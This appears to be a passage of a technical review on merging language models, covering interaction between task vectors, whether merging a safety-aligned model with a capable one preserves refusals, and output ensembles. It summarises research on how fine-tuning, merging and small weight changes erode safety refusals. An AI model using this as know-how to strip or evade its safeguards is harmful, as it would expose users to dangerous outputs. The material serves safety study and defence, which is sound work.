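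A controlled experiment gives better evidence that distance matters. Lee and colleagues continued training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one on Japanese web pages and one on medical abstracts. After each copy had trained on a billion tokens (words or word fragments), merging them did no harm. The researchers then trained both copies on up to a billion more tokens at five times the learning rate. Both specialists improved in their own domains, but the risk score passed the threshold and the merged model fell 20 points below the base model, as the researchers had predicted. Testing the specialists separately would have shown only the improvement.

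Their repair method, PRISM, averages the task vectors, then shrinks every change by an amount based on the interference and deletes any change smaller than that amount. It brought the flagged merges back to within half a point of the base model on general tests. The table shows how much of the specialized skills PRISM kept when they merged mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Coding (HumanEval) |
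|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Coding specialist | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| PRISM | 30.2 | 51.2 |

PRISM avoids the collapse, but its merged model is worse at mathematics than either specialist. PRISM changes the base model only 2.2% as much as the plain average does. When Lee and colleagues shrank the plain average's changes to the same size, it also scored about as well as the base on general tests, although PRISM did better on separate coding tests. Most of the repair therefore comes from making the changes to the base much smaller.

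The result also shows why researchers can disagree about whether a merged model has collapsed. Lee and colleagues compare the merged model with the base, while Cao and colleagues compare it with the specialists. A merge that loses every new skill and returns to the base would be harmless by Lee's standard but a collapse by Cao's.

### Merging models found in the wild

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) set a third standard in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They asked whether merging whatever fine-tunes people have published can produce a model that is better in general than both the base model and every model in the merge.

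One study used four Llama and Qwen base models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, and 12 public fine-tunes of each base, many with overlapping or conflicting purposes. For each base, it merged 15 random sets of each size (two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes), as well as all 12 together. It applied six merging methods and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks.

Of the six methods, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, reliably improved on the base model, and its gains were limited. The other five, including TIES and three that work on the main directions of each weight matrix, mostly brought no notable improvement.

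For TIES, the settings may be part of the reason. Hitit and colleagues kept the largest 10% of each model's changes, averaged them and multiplied the result by 0.1. By their formula, a change that only one of ten models made is added at a hundredth of its original size, so the merged model can hardly differ from the base. They chose these settings in earlier trials, which suggests that stronger TIES merges did no better.

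These benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning. A merged model could keep a specialist's skill without scoring higher on any of them, so the study is not evidence that public fine-tunes lose their skills when merged.

### Measuring epistasis between task vectors

None of these studies separates the interaction between task vectors from the effects of each one alone. Zhu and colleagues came closest to measuring epistasis as geneticists do, by comparing the joint effect of two task vectors with the sum of their separate effects. They trained adapters for mathematics, code, following instructions and safety on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with three random seeds each, and scaled all the task vectors to the same length. For each pair, they averaged their measurements over 36 combinations of strengths.

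They made the additive prediction in logits, the scores $\ell$ that a language model converts into probabilities for the next word:

$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_{A} + \ell_{B} - \ell_{0}$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the base model's score, and $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the scores with one task vector added. The epistasis $e$ for that word is the actual score with both vectors minus this prediction. Because logits behave like logarithms of probabilities, the prediction assumes that independent effects multiply probabilities. This corresponds to choosing the logarithmic scale in genetics.

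To summarise the differences over the whole vocabulary, Zhu and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Their interaction ratio is

$$R = \frac{\text{mean JSD}(p_{AB},\,p_{\text{add}})}{\text{mean JSD}(p_{AB},\,p_{0})}$$

where $p_{AB}$, $p_{\text{add}}$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities from the merged model, the prediction and the base. The numerator measures how wrong the prediction is, and the denominator how far the merge has moved from the base. Unlike $e$, the ratio is never negative, so it shows the amount of epistasis but not whether it helps or harms.

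A small $R$ can still mean a substantial interaction. Suppose the base gives two words equal scores, and each task vector alone puts the first word 1 point ahead. The predicted lead is then 2, which gives the first word a probability of 88%. If the actual lead is 1.5, the probability is 82% and $R$ is only 6.8%, although a quarter of the predicted lead is missing. $R$ is small because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference.

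The table shows $R$ for two pairs that share the same code adapters, measured on 60 prompts of each type.

| Type of prompt | Code + mathematics | Code + safety | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 |
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 |
| General instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 |

On code prompts, code and safety interact far more than code and mathematics do. The figure for code and safety is 8.5%, close to the 9.3% for two code vectors and far above the 0.5% or less for a random direction.

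The two merges appear tied on mathematics prompts partly because the ratio divides the interaction by how far the merge moved the outputs from the base model's. The interaction was about 2.4 times as large for code and safety as for code and mathematics, but the code and safety merge also moved the outputs about 2.3 times as far, so the ratios were about equal.

The contrast appeared in every other model that Zhu and colleagues tested. The table gives $R$ for code and safety minus $R$ for code and mathematics, in points.

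| Model and training | Code prompts | General instructions | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, all weights | 4.4 | 3.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapters | 6.0 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapters | 9.5 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapters | 4.9 | 5.3 | – |

Within the Qwen family, the contrast was largest in the largest model, which does not fit the idea that skills interact because a small network lacks the capacity for them.

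Before training adapters for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues also wrote down a prediction that each would interact strongly with safety and with instruction following, and weakly with mathematics. This gave four strong pairs and two weak ones, so there were eight ways to compare a strong pair with a weak one. All eight comparisons came out as predicted when they averaged $R$ over six types of prompt.

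The margin was small, since the lowest strong pair averaged 9.4% and the highest weak pair 8.5%. The eight comparisons also share adapters, so their successes are far from independent. Zhu and colleagues counted 12 ways to assign the predictions to the four original tasks, and only the one they had chosen got all eight right. The p-value is therefore 1/12, or 0.083, the lowest this design could give. All eight predictions were correct on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts, but only four were correct on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts.

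### How a prompt template hides the interaction

Developers usually fine-tune a model on prompts in a fixed template, with a standard introduction and headings around each request. Zhu and colleagues trained their adapters with the Alpaca template. They then compared two pairs, code with safety and code with mathematics, on 60 public coding problems with and without the template. Without it, the interaction ratio was 6.9 points higher for code and safety than for code and mathematics. When the same problems were put in the template, the difference was 0.3 points.

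They had expected any chat template to have this effect, but they were wrong. When they put the problems into ChatML, the Qwen models' own chat format, which was absent from the adapters' training data, the difference was 12.5 points.

Zhu's companion paper traces the effect to the denominator of $R$. The training template makes both adapters change the output strongly, so the merged model's average divergence from the base rises about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The interaction itself does not shrink. For example, if it were 0.002 in both cases, $R$ would be 8% without the template and 0.6% with it. Two other instruction templates had the same effect, but ordinary text of the same length did not.

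The template therefore hides the interaction only if we look at the ratio alone. The merged model's probabilities still differ from the additive prediction by at least as much as before, but this difference is now small compared with the total effect of the merge. The template also does not always lower the ratio. In Zhu's tests, $R$ within the template was 0.3% with two task vectors and 82% with six.

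The main measurements cover only the first word of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues fed the models reference answers and measured later words too, the contrast on code fell to 3.7 points, and a contrast of 1.9 points appeared on mathematics. The additive prediction is valid only for merges that add task vectors. TIES removes some of the changes, so its results differ from the prediction even where the skills do not interact.

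It is also unclear whether these interactions affect the quality of a model's work. Zhu and colleagues had the models write complete programs for two sets of coding problems and calculated the interaction in the share of programs that passed the tests. The difference between the two pairs was 4.1 points on one set (95% interval −2.4 to 12.6) and −0.1 on the other (−2.7 to 2.4). Both results are compatible with no difference, but the first is also compatible with a large one.

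## Merging a safe model with a capable one

Developers often have one model that refuses dangerous requests and another that is better at some skill, such as medicine or mathematics. Merging looks like a cheap way to get both qualities in one model, but the theory of epistasis suggests an argument that it can't work:

1. Safety and capability each depend on weights that work only in combination.
2. The set of weights that are both safe and capable is therefore not convex.
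3. Merging reaches only points between or near the parents.
4. A merged model therefore loses safety, capability or some of both.

This argument is an inference from the theory, not a published result. It describes a real danger, but each of its steps can fail.

### When synergy blocks a merge

Suppose a model has four settings, all 0 in the base model. Its safety is the product of the first two, and its capability is the product of the last two. The safe model has the settings (1, 1, 0, 0) and the capable model has (0, 0, 1, 1). Their average has every setting at 1/2, so it scores 1/4 on both safety and capability, although each parent scores 1 on one of them. If safety were the product of five settings, the average would keep 1/32 of it.

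Adding the two task vectors to the base gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which scores 1 on both safety and capability. Synergy among the safety changes, or among the capability changes, does no harm when both sets are added at full strength. For addition to fail too, the safety changes would have to interact badly with the capability changes.

The result also depends on where the capable model came from. If developers fine-tuned it from the safe model, both of its safety settings started at 1. As long as fine-tuning left them there, averaging the two models preserves safety completely and weakens only the new skill.

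The set of good models can be convex even when settings interact. In this example, the models with positive settings that score at least 0.81 on both qualities form a convex set. For instance, the safety settings (1, 0.81) and (0.9, 0.9) both score 0.81, and their midpoint scores 0.812.

Even if the set of models that are both safe and capable were convex, that would not guarantee a successful merge, because neither parent is in the set. A merge can succeed only if at least one of the models it can produce is in the set.

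### How safety depends on the weights

Safety seems to rely on a small part of a network. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which deleting 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, destroyed its safety. Deleting a similar share elsewhere left the model's capabilities intact.

Springer and colleagues want to explain why fine-tuning often makes an aligned model (one trained to behave as its developers intend) less safe, even when the training data are harmless. In their theory, the aligned model sits at the bottom of a valley that is steep in a few sensitive directions and nearly flat in the rest. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, the loss of safety is about

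$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction affects the model's answers to safety-related prompts.

Training on an unrelated task hardly moves the model in the sensitive directions at first, but the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path towards them. Springer and colleagues prove that when this happens, the distance moved in those directions early in training grows at least as fast as the square of the training time. The decline in safety grows with the square of that distance, and so at least as fast as the fourth power of the training time. If it grows at exactly that rate, training for twice as long does 16 times the damage.

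This theory supports the claim that safety depends on interacting weights, but counts against the claim that the set of safe models is not convex. Because the Fisher matrix never produces negative curvature, the models whose loss of safety stays below any given limit form a convex set within this approximation. That set is very thin in the sensitive directions.

The formula makes averaging look attractive, because averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from halves $\Delta$ and so cuts the loss of safety to a quarter. If the new skill grows in proportion to $\Delta$, the averaged model keeps half of the gain. Both results are inferred from the formula rather than stated in the paper, and they hold only for small changes.

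Fine-tuning can also damage safety when the new task doesn't directly conflict with it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples, choosing some sets whose gradients conflicted little with safety. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with none of the harmful requests in a test. In one model, avoiding conflict reduced compliance after fine-tuning from 83% to 54.2%. Even with the least conflicting examples, every model tested complied with more than 52% of the harmful requests. General drift away from the aligned model was enough to cause most of the damage.

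### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how far the weights of four aligned chat models, including Llama 2 chat, could move before the models stopped being safe. They moved each model's weights step by step in random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. At every step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for standard refusal phrases.

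Safety stayed at its original level until the changes to the model's weights reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. Outside it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but still wrote fluently. Scores in mathematics, history and policy instead peaked at the original model and declined gradually as the changes grew.

Part of this contrast may come from how the tests are scored. They count a response as either a refusal or not, so a gradual weakening of the model's tendency to refuse can look like a sudden drop. Right-or-wrong marking similarly produced the flat regions that Chen and colleagues found for other skills.

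Peng and colleagues also measured safety along the straight line between the original Llama 2 and its chat version, where any weighted average of the two models lies. Safety again barely changed near the chat model. A merge that stays close to an aligned model may therefore lose no measurable safety.

However, the basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computed an alignment direction by subtracting an unaligned model's weights from its aligned version's. Moving the weights far along this direction preserved safety, but moving them along directions produced by fine-tuning on harmful data quickly reduced it.

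Yang and colleagues treat movement at right angles to the alignment direction as the main source of danger, but that can't be the whole explanation. A random direction among billions of weights is also nearly at right angles to that direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models could move a long way in random directions without losing safety.

Springer and colleagues' theory offers a better explanation. If 100 directions out of 7 billion are sensitive, a random change puts about one part in 70 million of its squared length into them. Fine-tuning can put much more there, so a short fine-tuning step may do more damage than a long random one. The width of the basin in random directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular merge will be safe.

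Fine-tuning can also shrink the basin. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer models on 3,000 harmless instructions and measured the basins with Peng and colleagues' VISAGE score, which averages the safety margin over many random changes to the weights. A higher score means a larger basin.

| Model and training data | VISAGE | Harmful requests that succeeded |
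|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Random examples | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Examples with the largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| Examples with middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Random examples | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Examples with the largest gradients | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Examples with middling gradients | 59.3 | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients tended to require very short answers, unlike the long ones the aligned models normally give. A mismatch in format can apparently weaken a model's safety even without harmful content. A specialist model may therefore pass a safety test and still have less safety margin for a merge than the model it came from.

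Developers can keep a model's weights inside the basin if they train with safety in mind. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat on 100 harmful examples, and it then complied with 95.4% of 520 harmful requests. When they added 100 examples of safe behaviour to the training data, it complied with 0.2%. Yang and colleagues penalised movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning on data that contained up to 20% harmful examples. Averaged over several such mixtures, the penalty reduced the share of harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, and task accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 83.3% without it. These results show that weights can be both safe and capable, at least for these tasks.

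### Why a threshold does not average

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests if it is within a distance of 1 from the aligned model, and only 5% if it is further away. A medical fine-tune and a code fine-tune are each 0.9 from the aligned model, in directions at right angles to each other.

| Model | Distance from aligned model | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0 | 98% |
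| Medical fine-tune | 0.9 | 98% |
| Code fine-tune | 0.9 | 98% |
| Average of the two fine-tunes | 0.64 | 98% |
| Sum of both task vectors | 1.27 | 5% |

Both fine-tunes pass a safety test, and so does their average, but the model made by adding their task vectors fails badly. In refusal rates, the epistasis is 5 − 98 − 98 + 98 = −93 points. Yet the squared distances add (0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, or about 1.27²), so the interaction in the test results comes from the threshold alone.

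Now suppose a capable model's weights are a distance of 2.4 from the aligned model's, so it refuses only 5% of harmful requests. The two models' refusal rates average 51.5%, but averaging their weights equally produces a model at a distance of 1.2 from the aligned one, and it refuses only 5%. Giving the aligned model a 60% share reduces that distance to 0.96, and the merged model then refuses 98%.

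Suppose the coding score rises evenly along the line, from 40 at the aligned model to 80 at the capable one. The equal merge then scores 60 and the safer merge 56, so choosing the safer merge lowers coding by four points and raises refusal by 93. A threshold can therefore ruin a merge, but it also makes a good compromise possible if the developer tests enough mixing coefficients to find it.

The basin in this example is round, and therefore convex, but a real one may not be. Bach and colleagues define the basin only as a connected region around the aligned model, so the average of two safe models could still be unsafe.

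### Merges that kept both

In the best direct comparison, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Cohere's multilingual model Aya 23 on safety data, general data or a mixture with 15% safety data. They then merged the safety and general models and tested all the models in six languages.

They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and preference training, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers. In the table, "harm" is the percentage reduction in harmful answers compared with the original Aya 23, and "general" is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to Aya 23's on ordinary questions.

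| Model | Harm, supervised | General, supervised | Harm, preference | General, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| Mixture with 15% safety data | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
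| DARE with TIES | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

SLERP beat the data mixture on both measures with both kinds of training. With supervised training, its merged model also answered general questions better than either parent and kept 73% of the safety model's advantage over the general model in reducing harm. This contradicts the prediction that a merged model must lose one quality or the other, although no merge reduced harm as much as the safety model.

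The preference-trained models are a weaker test of merging a safe model with a capable one, because the parent trained only on safety data also had the higher general score.

Averages across languages also hid some large losses. With linear merging of the preference-trained models, safety in English was about 25 points worse than with the data mixture.

Aakanksha and colleagues let the blend vary from layer to layer for every method except linear merging, which may explain SLERP's advantage better than its curved path does. A single mixing coefficient limits the possible merges of two models to a line between them, but separate coefficients for 32 layers allow a 32-dimensional space of merges.

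Developers can also continue training after a merge. When Aakanksha and colleagues merged the supervised models and then applied preference training, harm fell by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% when they applied it before merging. But the general score was lower, at 74.0 instead of 78.0.

Cohere used both merging and further training for Command A, a model with 111 billion weights. Separate teams trained expert models in areas such as code, mathematics and safety, and the company combined them by linear averaging. The merged model scored on average only 1.8% below the experts. The largest drop was in code, but very few of the candidate merges failed badly at anything.

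Cohere made its experts easier to merge by starting them all from the same instruction-following model and also training each on a little data from the other areas. To find "collisions", where one expert damages another's skill, the company left one expert at a time out of the merge. Some collisions came from small differences in the training data's style or format, much like the format mismatches that Bach and colleagues link to lost safety.

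Command A is good evidence that a large company can combine safety with other skills, but not that averaging alone is enough. After merging, Cohere trained the model further on high-quality answers and human preferences. The company says this final stage had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully.

Smaller projects have merged safety into specialist models more directly. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues) introduces MergeAlign, which interpolates between the task vectors of a domain expert and an aligned model. Another version of the paper, *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, reports large safety gains in Llama 3 models for medicine and finance, with little or no loss of expertise.

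### Merging only some of the layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start with an aligned model that has lost some safety through fine-tuning and repair only the layers that seem responsible. They train a second adapter on examples of safe answers to harmful requests. Then, for each layer:

1. They subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's weights, which shows what alignment changed in that layer.
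2. They project the fine-tune's changes onto the directions in which alignment changed the layer.
3. They measure the cosine similarity between the fine-tune's changes and this projection.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, they average the fine-tune's changes with those of the safe adapter. Otherwise, they leave the layer alone.

The table shows results for models fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. "Harm" is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a separate safety model classified as unsafe.

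| Model | Maths, original | Maths, fine-tuned | Maths, SafeMERGE | Harm, original | Harm, fine-tuned | Harm, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

Three of the four merged models were better at mathematics than the fine-tune and gave fewer harmful answers than the original aligned model. A method that merges the aligned model into every layer kept only 50% to 93% of the gain in mathematics, and its models gave more harmful answers.

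The four-setting example leads us to expect these results when the specialist was trained from the safe model. The two models share most of what makes them safe, so the merge only has to repair the damage. Merging an aligned model with a specialist trained from an unaligned base is harder, because only one of the models has had safety training.

The choice of layers mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far their weights had moved instead of in which direction, Llama-3.1's mathematics score fell to 42.1, more than 30 points below the original model's, and Qwen-2's fell to 45.3, 13 points below.

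Dilution can't explain scores this low, because weakening the mathematics adapter would only bring the model back towards its original score. The safe adapter may lower mathematics scores by itself, or the two adapters' layers may not work together. Testing the safe adapter alone on mathematics would help distinguish these explanations.

### Merges that lost safety

The simplest way to lose safety in a merge is dilution. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models. As the base's share rose, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base's level. Such a merge has only one task vector, so interaction between task vectors can't have caused the drop.

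Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. A merge could still be less safe than its base model. The base may contain dangerous knowledge but follow instructions poorly, and the merge could follow them better while losing its refusals. The paper's claim that these merges are inherently at least as safe as the base, which is already public, therefore does not follow.

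Song and Zheng describe a similar trade-off when developers subtract a task vector to remove unwanted behaviour. Subtracting a lot often harms fluency and other skills, but subtracting only a little may leave the safety problem in place. Ilharco and colleagues avoided this trade-off when they made GPT-2 Large less toxic, so it is common but not inevitable.

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that merging aligned models with a misaligned one can also compromise the safety of the result. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, note that the remedy Hammoud and colleagues propose needs synthetic safety data and a new round of optimisation for every merge.

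Averaging with an unsafe model weakens the safe model's alignment changes and brings in the unsafe model's own behaviour, so this failure can happen without any interaction between the parents. Hammoud and colleagues' result is a strong reason to check every parent model, but it is not evidence that safety and skill are incompatible.

### When refusal survives and judgement does not

Safety involves several skills, and a merge can keep one and lose another. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a merge, in equal shares, of two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. One had learned to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and the other to refuse harmful requests even when users disguised them.

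The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000. As a control, the researchers trained another refusal model on only 9,000 examples and repeated every merge. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model classified correctly and the percentage of harmful requests it refused.

| Model | Classified, full data | Refused, full data | Classified, matched data | Refused, matched data |
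|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

With the full data, every merged model still refused harmful requests, but none could still do the classification task. The merged models also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma model. Someone who tested only harmful requests would have concluded that the merges had worked.

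The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so Choudhary and colleagues rightly conclude that they did not point in opposite directions. They could still interact, because interaction also depends on the curvature of the loss. In the four-setting example, the two safety changes are at right angles, yet neither has any effect without the other.

Choudhary and colleagues blame the unequal size of the two vectors. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the classification vector. This is a good explanation for the TIES result, because TIES favours larger changes. Where the two models' changes had opposite signs, TIES kept the refusal model's sign 73.5% of the time.

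Unequal size explains the linear merge less well. Averaging halves both vectors regardless of their lengths, but the longer one could still determine the output if the two behaviours call for different answers to the same prompt. Suppose that on a medical prompt the classifier's changes add 6 points to the score of the correct label, and the refusal model's changes add 10 points to the score of a refusal. At half strength they add 3 and 5, so the merged model refuses, even though the effects add exactly, without interference.

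This competition would also fit the very low classification scores. Random guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, but the original Gemma model scored 0.3%, presumably because it did not answer with a level at all. The merged models may also be failing to answer with a level. If so, they may still be able to tell how harmful a prompt is, and the title's claim that refusal overwrites recognition goes too far.

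The matched-data control casts some doubt on the size of the changes as the main cause. Training the refusal model on less data made large changes much rarer, but classification did not recover in the linear, SLERP or TIES merges. It improved only when DARE and TIES were combined, and that merged model also lost most of its refusals. Choudhary and colleagues interpret this reversal as support for their explanation, but acknowledge that the new refusal model was also weaker before merging, refusing 77% instead of 88%.

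Dilution is at least as likely an explanation for the linear merge. A short task vector trained on 9,000 examples may stop working at half strength. The refusal data is consistent with this, since the linear merge kept 92% of the refusal rate with the vector from the full data and 76% with the vector from the smaller set.

Choudhary and colleagues suggest merging the two vectors after scaling them to the same length. Running the classifier alone at half strength would be a simpler first test, since the refusal model could not affect the result.

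They also looked for damage inside the network by finding which attention heads (small units that pass information between words) each model needed. The linear merge still needed 43% of the heads that only the classifier had used, and the SLERP merge needed 67%. But the two merges had almost identical weights and scores, so the difference is probably noise in the method.

### Which failures point to interaction

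Few of these failures are good evidence that safety and capability interact. Dilution is enough to explain the failures in merges between a chat model and its base, and it may explain the lost classifier. The best candidates for interaction are cases where a merged model did worse than its parents in a way that weaker task vectors would not produce.

Two such cases are SafeMERGE with the wrong choice of layers and Aakanksha and colleagues' TIES merge of preference-trained models. The TIES merge kept nearly all of the safety model's reduction in harm, but its general score of 63.6 was below both parents' scores of 70.7 and 75.0. Uniform dilution would have weakened safety too, and a merge dominated by the safety model should have scored about 75. The cause could be interaction between the merged changes, or the loss of the changes that TIES deleted.

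Zhu and colleagues measured more interaction between code and safety than between code and mathematics, but found no clear effect on code quality. The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. Safety and skill can interfere with each other, but developers can usually overcome this by choosing the parent models, layers and coefficients carefully. Developers who can't find a good merge can instead keep both models and combine their outputs.

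### Safety on fixed prompts

Nearly all of these experiments measure safety with a fixed list of harmful requests. Ma and colleagues' benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, also tests merged models against adversaries who adapt their requests to the model. Scores on the fixed list did not predict how well a model resisted these adversaries, and some merged models that looked equally safe on the list differed greatly against them.

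The weakness often came from the base model rather than the merge. Some aligned models were already fragile despite passing the fixed test, and the models merged from them inherited the problem. Others stayed robust after merging. A tester therefore has to run the same adaptive test on the original model to find out how merging affected safety.

The main part of the study covered 120 merged models, made from three bases with four merging methods and five strengths. The methods gave nearly the same results on the fixed prompts, so the choice of task vector mattered much more than the choice of method. On those prompts, adding a mathematics skill made the weakly aligned base less safe, but not the two strongly aligned ones.

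Ma and colleagues found that the mathematics skill's apparent safety benefit for the two strongly aligned models came mostly from how the automatic judges had scored requests for copyrighted text.

They also found that ordinary skill vectors were nearly at right angles to the weight directions most closely tied to refusal, while vectors from models whose refusals had been deliberately removed overlapped with those directions. Developers can check for this overlap before merging, without any data. But a merge that passes the check may still be unsafe, because the check can't detect a weakness that the base model already had, or damage that a harmless skill causes in other directions.

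## Averaging outputs instead of weights

Two networks can work well as an ensemble even if averaging their weights produces a network that works badly. For the perfect pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight network, averaging the outputs gives the correct answer, but averaging the weights does not. Each member of an ensemble runs with its own complete set of weights, so weights that work only in combination stay together.

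The usual loss functions are convex in a network's prediction, though not in its weights, so the loss of several networks' averaged prediction is never higher than the average of their individual losses.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much an ensemble gains under squared error. Let $y$ be the right answer, $f_i$ the prediction of model $i$, and $\bar f$ the weighted mean of the predictions, with positive weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. Each model's error splits into two parts:

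$$f_i - y = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted mean over the models eliminates the cross term, because the differences from $\bar f$ cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \sum_i w_i (f_i - y)^2 - \sum_i w_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

For squared error, an ensemble's error equals its members' mean error minus a measure of their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The ambiguity can't be negative, so the ensemble's error is never higher than its members' mean error.

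Suppose the right answer is 10 and two models predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. The ensemble predicts the average, 11, so its squared error is 1, and the ambiguity accounts for the other 9. If the models had predicted 12 and 14 instead, their squared errors would be the same, but the ensemble would predict 13 and have a squared error of 9. Identical models have no ambiguity, so an ensemble of them is no more accurate than one model alone.

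Calculating the ambiguity doesn't require knowing the right answer. Since the members' mean error is always at least as large as the ambiguity, strong disagreement proves that some members are wrong. Even when the members agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

Language models usually train on log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability they give the correct next word. If two models give it 90% and 50%, their mean loss is 0.40, but averaging their probabilities gives 70% and a loss of 0.36. An ensemble can also multiply the two models' probabilities for each word, take the square root and rescale the results to sum to 1. If there are only two possible words, this gives the correct one 75% and a loss of 0.29. *Combining Predictors* describes an ambiguity decomposition for this kind of averaging too, so the same guarantee applies.

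### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee compares the ensemble with its average member, so the ensemble can still be worse than its best member. In the example with predictions of 12 and 14, the ensemble's error is 9, while the better model's is 4. Krogh and Vedelsby note that the best weight for a poor member may be zero. Similarly, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that removing a weak member from an ensemble of models that score edited images improved the results, even though it made the ensemble less diverse.

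The guarantee also fails for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose three models estimate the chance that an answer is harmful, and a filter blocks the answer if their average estimate is at least 50%. For one harmful answer they estimate 55%, 55% and 10%. The average is 40%, so the filter lets the answer through, although two of the models would have blocked it. A majority vote would block it, but voting has no guarantee either. If each of three models gets only one of three yes-or-no questions right, and each gets a different one right, the majority is wrong on all three.

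Members that make the same errors gain little from averaging. If $M$ models have errors with a mean of zero, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the ensemble's expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Averaging the outputs of five models with independent errors cuts the expected error by 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models cuts it by 32%, and no number of models can cut it by more than 40%.

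A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and averaging the probabilities at each step does not average whole answers. Suppose one model always answers "Ada Lovelace" and another always answers "Alan Turing". An average of whole answers would give each name half the time. But if the ensemble averages at each step and starts with "Ada", the second model's probabilities still affect the next word. If the second model would follow "Ada" with "Turing", the ensemble will sometimes answer "Ada Turing", which neither model would write on its own.

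To average whole answers exactly, the ensemble would have to weight each model by the probability it gave to the text so far. Without this weighting, a safe model may have to continue an opening it would never have written itself, such as "Sure, here is how". Tests of the answers it writes alone are weak evidence of how it would continue such an opening.

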